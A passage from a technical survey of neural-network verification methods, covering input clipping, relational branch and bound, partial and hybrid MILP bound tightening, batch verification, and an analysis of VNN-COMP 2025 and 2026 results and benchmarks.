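| Method | lsnc | acasxu | nn4sys |
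|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but the time did not fall in proportion. It removed 96% of the cases on lsnc but saved only 27% of the time, and on nn4sys the time nearly doubled even though it removed about half of the cases. It verified only one more problem on acasxu and no additional problems on lsnc or nn4sys.

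Clipping made more difference on hard control problems, where the verifier must prove that a controller stabilizes a system over a large region of states. On one quadrotor model, the verifier did not finish in three days without clipping. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. A version with a larger region was feasible only with complete clipping, which took 29 hours and processed nearly 1.5 billion cases.

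When the search splits neurons instead of inputs, each split becomes a linear condition on the input through the bounds CROWN has already computed. Complete clipping of every neuron would take too long, so the program uses BaBSR's score to choose the most important ones. Zhou and colleagues ran the methods on the same hardware, which allows a comparison of cuts and clipping. The figures are the percentage of problems verified:

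| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| cifar100 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts helped more than clipping on the two smaller networks, while clipping helped more on the two benchmarks with large networks, where combining them did better than using either alone. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS reached 51.0% in this evaluation and 51.5% with clipping, both below the 54.5% in its original evaluation. Differences of a few percentage points between papers may therefore reflect settings and hardware as much as the method.

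Clipping works with any split that gives a linear condition, so it doesn't require ReLU. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, it raised the share of verified problems from 59% to 61%. The average time per verified problem fell from 22 to 11 seconds, and the number of cases fell by nearly 45%.

### Comparing two runs of a network

Certifying a network's robustness on one image doesn't guarantee its robustness on others. Global robustness requires that for any two inputs in a large region that differ by at most ε per coordinate, a given output differs by at most δ. To check this, a verifier has to analyze two runs of the same network at once. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts branch and bound to this problem.

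The SABRE method tracks the difference between the two runs at every neuron. If the pre-activations differ by Δh, the ReLU outputs differ by between 0 and Δh. Suppose Δh ranges over [−1, 1]. The possible pairs of pre-activation and output differences form one triangle for positive Δh and another for negative Δh, which meet at the origin. A convex relaxation has to fill in the space between them, so at Δh = 0 it allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 in either direction, although equal pre-activations always give equal outputs. SABRE splits on the sign of Δh, which leaves one triangle in each case and removes this error.

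SABRE splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs, whereas an ordinary search splits on whether the neuron is on or off in one of them. Fukuda and colleagues argue that splitting on the difference is more effective because the property itself concerns a difference. To choose the neuron, SABRE follows BaBSR's idea of estimating the benefit of each split, using that neuron's terms in the dual of the two-run problem. On 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance, digit, object and traffic-sign networks, it solved more problems in less time than searches that split individual neurons, and it also did better than choosing differences at random.

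Unlike β-CROWN, SABRE remains incomplete however long it runs, because knowing the sign of the difference between two pre-activations doesn't make the neuron linear. For example, pre-activations of 1 and 2 have the same difference as −2 and −1, but the outputs differ by 1 in the first case and by 0 in the second. Some relaxation error therefore remains after every possible split.

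## Exact solvers applied to selected neurons

A branch-and-bound search analyzes the margin exactly, but for most inner neurons it keeps the pre-activation bounds that a relaxed method computed at the start. An exact solver can instead tighten those bounds by finding the true range of some neurons, or something close to it. A relaxed analysis then uses the tighter ranges in every later layer.

The extended version of the small network, whose third hidden neuron takes m as its pre-activation, shows what there is to gain:

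| Method | Range for m |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| Triangle linear program | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| MILP | 0.5 to 4.5 |

Only the MILP shows that the neuron is always on, so it no longer needs a triangle and adds no error to later layers.

This MILP has two binary variables. In a deep network it would have one for every unstable neuron in the preceding layers, and the verifier would have to solve it twice per inner neuron. The methods below differ mainly in how they limit that work.

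### Progressive bound tightening

Many neurons don't need tight bounds, because once the bounds show that a neuron is stable, tightening them further would not change how the MILP encodes it. Tjeng and colleagues use this in a procedure called progressive bound tightening, which runs bounding methods on each neuron from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one shows that the neuron is stable. Their experiments use interval arithmetic first, then the triangle linear program.

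On the digit classifier used for the ablation tests, computing the bounds took 3.44 seconds per image with this procedure and 7.66 seconds when the verifier solved linear programs for every neuron. The main solve explored 1.91 nodes on average in both cases, so the faster procedure did not weaken the encoding. The same reasoning removes a class from the problem if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another class's score, because that class can never win. On this network, the verifier eliminated 6.57 classes per image on average.

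The ablation also shows why the encoding should use l and u separately. Several earlier verifiers replaced both with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u. A neuron with range [−2, 18] then gets the triangle for [−18, 18], whose height at h = 0 is 9 instead of 1.8. Using M raised the average total time from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, and most of the increase came from computing the bounds.

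Tjeng and colleagues suggest placing a dual bound such as Wong and Kolter's between the intervals and the linear program. But they never use the MILP solver on inner neurons, so a neuron like the third one in the extended network still gets a binary variable in the main solve.

### RefineZono

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, a verifier that runs the zonotope analysis DeepZ and, after each layer of weights, uses a solver to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. Tighter ranges narrow or remove the gap between the two parallel lines that DeepZ puts around each unstable ReLU, which improves the analysis of every later layer.

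RefineZono applies MILP, its most powerful solver, to the early layers, where the problems are smallest. It applies linear programs to the next layers and can use only zonotopes for the last ones. Each MILP has a time limit, but a solver that stops early still returns valid bounds.

The program also ranks the neurons within a layer. It drops those that are always off, ranks the rest separately by the width of their range and by the sum of their absolute output weights, and adds the two ranks. The best-ranked neurons get the full time limit, and a second group gets a fraction of the average time the first group took.

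In the paper's worked example, zonotopes alone give a lower bound of 1.65 on the correct class's score and an upper bound of 3.6 on the rival's, which is not enough to prove robustness. Using MILP to bound the second layer and linear programming to bound the last raises the lower bound to 3.25 and reduces the upper bound to 3, so the correct class always scores higher.

If the proof still fails, RefineZono can pass its bounds to a full MILP, which makes the method exact. On an MNIST network called 3×50, at radius 0.03, the exact method took 28 seconds per image on average. The same MILP took 35 seconds with bounds from linear programs and 123 seconds with bounds from intervals. All three proved 85% of the images robust. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, RefineZono split the input region into 6,300 parts and proved a difficult property in 227 seconds, less than a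 quarter of the previous best time.

Larger networks were out of reach for the full MILP, so Singh and colleagues compared RefineZono with relaxed verifiers there. They took the first 100 test images and kept the correctly classified ones. The table shows the percentage proved robust:

| Network and radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, 0.07 | 38 | 53 | 53 (381 s) |
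| MNIST 6×100, 0.02 | 31 | 47 | 67 (194 s) |
| MNIST 9×100, 0.02 | 28 | 44 | 59 (246 s) |
| MNIST 6×200, 0.015 | 13 | 32 | 39 (567 s) |
| MNIST 9×200, 0.015 | 12 | 30 | 38 (826 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.12 | 7 | 13 | 21 (748 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig, 0.2 | 79 | 78 | 80 (193 s) |
| MNIST ConvSuper, 0.1 | 97 | 97 | 97 (665 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6×100, 0.0012 | 31 | 46 | 46 (765 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 0.03 | 17 | 21 | 21 (550 s) |

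RefineZono proved robustness for more images than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks, but DeepPoly took under a second per image on the fully connected ones. Training affected verification time more than network size did. ConvBig, which has about 35,000 neurons and was trained for robustness, took a quarter as long to verify as ConvSmall, which has 3,604 neurons and was not trained for robustness.

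These gains are now mainly of historical interest, because β-CROWN later proved 72.7% of images robust in 7 seconds each on what appears to be the same ConvSmall network at the same radius. The neuron ranking contributed little. When Singh and colleagues reversed it on the 9×200 network, so that the least promising neurons came first, RefineZono proved only two fewer images robust.

### Partial MILP

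RefineZono's MILP encodes every unstable neuron before the target exactly and relies on a time limit to stop the solver. Partial MILP instead limits the number of binary variables. It makes z binary at K chosen neurons and lets it take any value from 0 to 1 at the others, which keeps their triangle relaxations. The bound is valid whichever neurons are chosen, because all values the network can produce remain feasible in the relaxed problem.

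In the small network, using one binary variable to encode neuron a exactly while relaxing b raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, which is enough to certify robustness. Encoding b exactly and relaxing a instead leaves the bound at −0.5.

Liao and colleagues compute all the bounds of a network this way:

1. Bound the first hidden layer with intervals, which are exact there.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, choose the K earlier neurons that matter most for its range.
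3. Minimize and maximize its pre-activation with those K neurons exact and the rest relaxed.
4. Use the results as l and u, and repeat for each later layer up to the output.

Each solve needs at most 2ᴷ linear programs, so a network with N neurons needs at most 2N·2ᴷ. This total grows exponentially with K but only linearly with the number of solves. A search that splits neurons could have to examine up to 2ᴺ cases for a single margin, although it usually discards most of them early. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so the verifier can bound them in parallel.

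With K = 0, the algorithm is LP-ALL, the tightest method under the convex relaxation barrier. Binary variables let it go beyond that barrier, and a measurement on the third layer of a small MNIST network shows how quickly the cost then grows:

| Exact neurons | Average width of the ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 s |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 s |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 s |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 s |
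| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 s |

The first 20 binary variables bring about 70% of the possible improvement in just over 1% of the time.

The approach goes back to *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which refines ranges layer by layer with a limited number of integer variables. Its tool, LayR, also handles sigmoid and tanh, using each extra variable to divide the curve into shorter pieces. To keep the problems small, LayR encodes only a sliding window of the last few layers before the target and takes the ranges at the start of the window as given. This loses the relations between neurons that arise before the window, so adding variables no longer guarantees convergence to the exact range.

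Huang and colleagues measured how much LayR narrowed the range of the correct class's score, using four images per network. On a five-layer sigmoid network with 500 neurons, LayR narrowed the range by 26% to 55% in about 16 minutes. On a CIFAR-10 network with 87,394 neurons, where the window covered only two layers, it narrowed the range by 2% to 4% in two to three hours.

### Choosing the neurons

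LayR ranks a neuron in a fully connected layer by its output weight times the width of its range, divided by the number of integer variables it already has. Liao and colleagues compare a version of this score with two others.

The global score comes from the branching rules BaBSR and FSB. For the small network, the score is the size of the relaxation term, l·max(ν, 0).

The solution-aware score uses the solution of the triangle linear program. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the score is the absolute value of its output weight multiplied by the difference between its relaxed output and its true ReLU output at that solution. In the small network, only neuron a has a relaxed output that differs from its true output there, and the difference is 1.

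| Score | Neuron a | Neuron b | Choice | Bound with that neuron exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times range | 4 | 8 | b | −0.5 |
| Global | 1 | 2 | b | −0.5 |
| Solution-aware | 1 | 0 | a | 0.5 |

To score a neuron one layer further back, the program replaces its relaxed output with the true one and computes the total effect on the target. If the next neuron's output lies on the top edge of its triangle, that output changes by u/(u − l) times the change in its input. If it lies on the lower edges, it changes as the real ReLU would.

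Liao and colleagues prove that the score is at least as large as the improvement from making that one neuron exact. The corrected values satisfy all the constraints of the problem in which the neuron is exact, so that problem's optimum can't improve on the old one by more than the score. If a neuron's score is zero, making only that neuron exact therefore gives no improvement.

A neuron with a score of 0 may still be needed together with others. For example, if the small network's margin is changed to 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), the true minimum is 0.5 and the relaxed minimum is −0.5, which the linear program reaches at both (1, −1) and (1, 1). If the solver returns (1, −1), the scores are 1 for a and 0 for b. But encoding only neuron a exactly leaves the bound at −0.5, because the solution moves to (1, 1), where the relaxation gives b the wrong output. The proof needs both neurons to be exact,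 even though b's score is 0.

On the fourth layer of CNN-B-Adv, the CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, 10 neurons chosen by the solution-aware score gave ranges as narrow as 22 neurons chosen by the global score. Four neurons chosen by the solution-aware score gave ranges as narrow as 24 chosen by weight times range. These figures come from one image, and a second image showed a similar pattern. Running times differed less than the neuron counts, because many of the global score's extra neurons neither tighten the bound nor slow the solver.

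Liao and colleagues also used the solution-aware score to set the solver's branching order, but this slowed the solver. With 60 exact neurons, it took 971 seconds in that order, compared with 281 seconds in the global score's order and 306 seconds in the solver's own order. Because the solution-aware score depends on a single solution, its order suits only the part of the search tree that contains that solution.

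### Neurons that need no binary variable

Some neurons can be left without a binary variable without loosening the bound. The upper limit of m = 4.5 − ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(b) is reached when both outputs are as low as possible. The lowest point of the triangle at any pre-activation is the true ReLU output, so the linear program already gives the exact answer of 4.5. For the lower limit, the solver raises the outputs to the triangles' top edges, which can lie above the true ReLU outputs, so the result may not be exact.

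In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) turn this into a general rule by writing ReLU(h) as (h + |h|)/2. When minimizing, an absolute value needs a binary variable only if its coefficient in the objective is negative. When maximizing, the sign reverses. Each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer therefore needs a binary variable for only one of its target's two limits, which halves the total. Neurons in earlier layers generally keep their binary variables because they appear in the constraints.

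The worst-case number of combinations also depends on how the neurons are split between the two problems. If p of n neurons need a variable for the lower limit and the other n − p need one for the upper limit, there are at most 2ᵖ + 2ⁿ⁻ᵖ combinations. For ten neurons, this is 64 when five weights are positive and five are negative, and 1,025 when all the weights have the same sign.

LayerABS, the verifier built on this rule, treats each inner layer in turn as the last one and passes the tightened ranges forward. It reduced verification time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN and up to 58.3% compared with Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. The encoding alone saved up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP, which the paper writes with the single constant M. If the experiments also used M, the saving might be smaller compared with an encoding that uses separate limits.

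### Hybrid MILP

Computing a range for every neuron wastes time on easy images, which a branch-and-bound search can settle in seconds. In their Hybrid MILP method, Liao and colleagues therefore run α,β-CROWN first, for 10 seconds on smaller networks and 30 on larger ones, and use partial MILP only on the images it leaves undecided.

For the fully connected networks, the program treats 48 neurons exactly when bounding the second hidden layer, then 21, 11 and 6 for the next three layers, and 14 for the output. The numbers fall with depth because the problems grow. It adds up to three more neurons if their scores exceed 0.01. On CNN-B-Adv, it uses 200 exact neurons for the second layer, none for the third and between 45 and 300 for the output.

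The tests used the first 100 images of each dataset and ran on a machine with a 32-core processor and two graphics cards. Partial MILP used 20 processor threads. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN runs a full MILP on early layers before its search.

| Network and radius | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
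|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, 0.026 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200, 0.015 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100, 0.026 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200, 0.015 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500, 0.035 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | not run | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | not run | 11% (417 s) |
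| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 8/255 | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | not run | 0% (2 s) |

On the six difficult networks, the undecided share fell from 20–58% to 8–15%. α,β-CROWN gained little from more time, settling at most five more images per network when its limit was raised from 30 to 2,000 seconds. The paper reports α,β-CROWN's time on the 8×100 network as 1,163 seconds in one table and 930 in another, both far longer than Hybrid MILP's 61 seconds.

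The averages include images that α,β-CROWN settles almost immediately. Dividing the extra time by the share of images passed to partial MILP gives about 70 seconds per difficult image on the 5×100 network, about 13 minutes on the 6×500 network and half an hour on CNN-B-Adv. Solve time also depends on the radius. For one image on the 6×500 network, the average solve took 1.4 seconds at radius 0.035 and 44.6 seconds at 0.1.

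A full MILP uses the same solver without any relaxation, but this exact encoding is better only if the solver can finish. On the 5×100 network, with 10,000 seconds per image, full MILP proved 40% of images robust, while Hybrid MILP proved 77%. In another test on a small network, a full MILP with a time limit took 407 seconds to narrow a layer's ranges as much as partial MILP did in 21 seconds.

Tightening the inner layers contributes to this result. In the 5×100 network, partial MILP gave clearly narrower ranges for the third layer when it had also bounded the second layer than when a linear program had. This supports solving many small problems, one for each neuron, rather than a few large ones for the output.

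The evidence covers only seven networks, and Liao and colleagues chose six of them because branch and bound struggles on them. Five of those six are fully connected digit classifiers. On the ResNet, which Wong and colleagues' method had made easy to verify, no undecided images remained for partial MILP to resolve. With 100 images per network, a difference of one percentage point is a single image. Liao and colleagues also set the number of neurons to treat exactly by experiment, and a new architecture might need different settings.

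The Hybrid MILP experiments did not include GCP-CROWN because it needs a commercial solver that the researchers could not obtain. They infer that Hybrid MILP is more accurate from the results in GCP-CROWN's own paper, where it beat β-CROWN by only two percentage points on CNN-B-Adv. That comparison used different images and shorter running times. Hybrid MILP proved about 51% of images robust on this network, where attacks showed that at most 62% could be. BICCOS, a later method that uses cuts as GCP-CROWN does, proved between 51.0% and 54.5% on a set where the limit was 65%. Neither Hybrid MILP nor BICCOS is clearly better on these figures, but both are well above the semidefinite dual's 32.8%.

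### Full MILP on early layers

Refined β-CROWN uses a full MILP to compute very tight ranges for as many early neurons as the MILP can handle, then starts one branch-and-bound search from those ranges. On the two five-layer networks, this worked almost as well as Hybrid MILP. On the eight-layer networks, the full MILP could handle only a fraction of the neurons, and Refined β-CROWN left six to eight more images per hundred undecided than Hybrid MILP did. Liao and colleagues report that Refined β-CROWN does not scale to the two larger difficult networks.

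In the ZonoDual comparison, β-CROWN proved 69.9% of images robust on the 5×100 network and 73.5% on the 8×200 network, with help from a MILP solver on the inner bounds. Without that help, α,β-CROWN proved only 40% and 37% in Liao and colleagues' tests, even with 2,000 seconds per image. OptC2V, the tighter single-neuron relaxation, proved 42.9% and 52.8% on what appear to be the same networks, without splitting any neurons. The image sets differ in size, but the gap is large enough to suggest that β-CROWN's lead on these networks came more from exact inner bounds than from fast splitting.

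### Sharing exact work between images

Measuring certified accuracy requires verifying many images, and similar images often lead to similar calculations. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this similarity to speed up exact verification. Their verifier, BaVerLy, bounds each image's perturbation ball separately up to some inner layer, then verifies a small batch of balls together from that layer to the output.

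BaVerLy gives each ball in the batch a binary variable and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1. The limits for the ball whose variable is 1 then apply to every neuron in the layer. A single box around the whole batch would allow outputs that no ball can produce. For example, if two neurons both have outputs in [0, 1] for the first ball and in [3, 4] for the second, the box would also allow the pair (0, 4).

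If the MILP has no solution with a wrong label, every ball in the batch is robust. Otherwise, the variable equal to 1 identifies a suspect ball. The counterexample may be false, because the joint problem keeps the ranges from the earlier layers but not the equations behind them. BaVerLy therefore checks the suspect separately with a full MILP, reusing its bounds, so the method remains exact. It then continues with the rest of the batch.

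To form the batches, BaVerLy runs each original image through the network, records which neurons are on, and groups images whose patterns differ at the fewest neurons. A neuron that is on for one image and off for another must be unstable for the pair, so grouping similar patterns keeps the number of binary variables low. BaVerLy learns a good batch size during the run by tracking how many balls it proves per second with each size.

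On 20 groups of 100 images, each from a single class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify run on one image at a time, with speedups from 1.4 to 4.1. In the best case, the total time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. On the first 100 test images, which mix the classes, the speedup ranged from 1.4 to 2.6. The separate limits for each ball were essential. A version that put one box around each batch at the input proved at most two balls robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy settled all 98 balls in the same group in 1.36 hours.

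However, the baseline is slow. Even in the best case, BaVerLy took about three and a half minutes per image on a network with 500 ReLUs, and 96 of the 100 images were robust. A short run of a relaxed or branch-and-bound verifier, as in Hybrid MILP, might have settled many of the robust ones first. The remaining images would probably be those closest to a change of label, which are the least suited to batching. In BaVerLy's tests, the balls that needed a separate check tended to be those where the network's top two scores were close.

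## What competitions and difficult benchmarks show

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on networks they chose. The annual competition VNN-COMP gives researchers less control over the comparison, because its organizers run every tool on tasks that many groups propose.

### The rules in 2026

In each task, a tool is given a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or return a counterexample before time runs out. Related tasks form a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. Many concern the robustness of image classifiers. Others test whether a collision-avoidance network gives the right advice, or whether a network's settings for a power grid stay close to the physical limits.

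Each team chooses one of three equally priced cloud machines. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have a graphics card but fewer processors. The eight highest-ranked tools all ran on the one with 32 processors and an A10G graphics card. Tasks have short time limits, such as 20 seconds on the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP, 100 seconds on CIFAR-100, and 116 seconds on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

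A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and an undecided task earns nothing. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. This gives tasks in small benchmarks more weight. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 tasks and cersyve, which concerns safety certificates for controllers, has 12, so one correct answer on cersyve adds 90 times as much to the total. Speed earns no extra points, so the tools PyRAT and NNV each earned 10 on the first ACAS Xu task, although PyRAT took 2 seconds and NNV took 98.

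### The leading tools

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN combines optimized slopes, multipliers for splits, and cuts from both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. On smaller networks it also uses a MILP solver, with inner bounds from α-CROWN. PyRAT propagates zonotopes and splits either the input box or the neurons. NeuralSAT borrows its search from solvers for logical formulas, which learn from each failed combination of choices so as not to repeat it.

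Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It is a hybrid in nearly every sense used so far, combining bound propagation, zonotopes, optimized slopes, a MILP solver, and branch and bound on a graphics card. It also uses star sets, which describe a layer's possible values by linear constraints. The team describes the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", but most of the other parts are published methods. Competently combining known methods therefore seems to be enough to come within 3% of the winner's score.

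The 65-point gap between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck is weak evidence about how their bounds compare. About 39 of those points come from a traffic-sign benchmark on which no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Another 13 points come from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, where Vibecheck proved five fewer properties.

Participants also propose many of the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. This did not help the tool against Vibecheck, which scored slightly higher on those seven. α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on every benchmark except three that its own team proposed. The choice of benchmarks mattered more for PyRAT, since half of its 530-point deficit comes from the same seven.

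One of the three was a vision-transformer benchmark, where ACT, the tool that placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties. The rescaling therefore gave α,β-CROWN only 61.5 points for its 123 proofs. The benchmark leaves out properties whose counterexamples are easy to find, so an unsound proof there could easily go unnoticed.

### Search against relaxation alone

SuperSimple is a deliberately plain baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if the property is still undecided. It uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so comparing the two is a better test of what search adds than comparing two unrelated tools.

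SuperSimple proved 544 properties, or 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982, but this comparison is unfair to relaxation. SuperSimple appears in the results of only 16 benchmarks, on which α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties. Two of the 16, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), leave out images that plain CROWN can certify, which removes most of what a tool like SuperSimple could prove. Without these two, α,β-CROWN's count falls to 1,341 and SuperSimple's share rises to 41%.

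Even the corrected share averages over very different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple proved | α,β-CROWN proved |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| CORA, fully connected image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift, digits | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 14 | 59 |
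| Object detection (Yolo) | 8 | 66 |

On the malware classifiers, relaxation settles almost every instance, leaving little for search to add. Kaulen suggests that a benchmark like this has become too easy to measure progress. On CORA, α,β-CROWN's additional methods produced only four more proofs, though the time limit there averages 30 seconds. Search plays a larger role on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and the taxiing networks, which have four. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, which a verifier can handle easily. Doing the same for an image with thousands of inputs would produce far too many boxes to check.

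SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card, which further confounds the comparison. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on such a card. Another entrant, nnenum, is an exact verifier based on star sets, and it ran on the same type of processor-only machine as SuperSimple. On the networks with few inputs, it proved 139 ACAS Xu properties and 59 taxiing properties, as many as α,β-CROWN on each, so the advantage of exact reasoning on these two benchmarks doesn't depend on the graphics card. On the large image networks, no similar comparison separates the effect of the graphics card from that of exact reasoning, and SuperSimple may have run out of time on some of them.

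The 41% figure is also not an estimate for networks in general, because people propose tasks they expect to be difficult. ReluSplitter, an extreme case, takes networks from older benchmarks and rewrites many of them to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which loosens the relaxations.

SuperSimple's attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's total and slightly more than NeuralSAT found. Relaxation does not explain this result, because attacks use no bounds. Attacks account for a large part of any tool's score.

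### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark of networks trained to be certifiable. It uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, four for CIFAR-10 and two for TinyImageNet. Before choosing the tasks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, or about 5%. These alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% on the CIFAR-10 networks for radius 8/255 to 14.3% on a wide network for radius 2/255.

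The wide network's certified accuracy is 60.3%, against 66.0% for a narrower network trained for the same radius. But if every image left undecided by a timeout were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%. We therefore don't yet know which is more robust, and a researcher who compared only their certified accuracy could discard the better network.

For the competition, Kaulen sorted each network's tasks by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew ten:

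- two settled within 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

Timeouts thus make up 30% of the 60 selected tasks, six times their share of the full set. For the wide network at 8/255, where only 1.3% of tasks timed out, the factor is more than 20. The results need to be read with this in mind:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
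|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

α,β-CROWN left 37% of these tasks undecided, although it had left only 5% of the full set undecided. The selection explains most of the difference. α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of the 60 tasks in Kaulen's own runs, and it settled 38 in the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes.

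The selection puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it includes 18 tasks on which that tool had already failed. A verifier with different strengths might have found some of them easy. α,β-CROWN still came first, so its lead here is more convincing than it looks from the score alone.

SuperSimple's result of zero is harder to interpret. It proved none of the 12 tasks in the sample that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds. Its bounds may have been too loose, or too slow to compute without a graphics card, and some of the 12 may have had counterexamples. The benchmark has too few easy tasks to show whether relaxation generally fails on certifiably trained networks.

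### The 2025 results

The field was smaller a year earlier, with seven tools scored on 16 main-track benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN, which had just added clipping, won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The organizers also scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, which raised α,β-CROWN to the full 1,600 and swapped fifth and sixth place but left the top four in the same order.

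Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on bound propagation combined with branch and bound, run on graphics cards. The 2026 organizers reached the same conclusion.

Scores from the two years are a poor measure of progress because they are relative to the best tool and the benchmarks changed. NeuralSAT fell from 89% of the possible points to 72%, and from second place to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. Part of the drop came from penalties for rejected answers, without which it would have come third in 2026. α,β-CROWN's proofs rose from 1,493 to 1,982, but on about 50% more benchmarks. One of the organizers' ideas for future editions is to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

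### How verifiers complement one another

A ranking by totals can also hide a tool that solves few problems overall, including some that no other tool can solve. On the Challenging Certified Training tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and Vibecheck proved 22. The totals don't show how many properties both tools proved, so together they could have proved anywhere from 27 to 49.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured this overlap directly. The study ran eight exact verifiers, five on processors and three on graphics cards, with their default settings. It used 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from the literature, with 100 images each, a radius of 0.012 and an hour per image. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of problems that would go unsolved if it were removed from the set. These are the results on ReLU networks without max-pooling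 for the three tools that use graphics cards:

| Verifier | MNIST solved | MNIST, solved by no other | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10, solved by no other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

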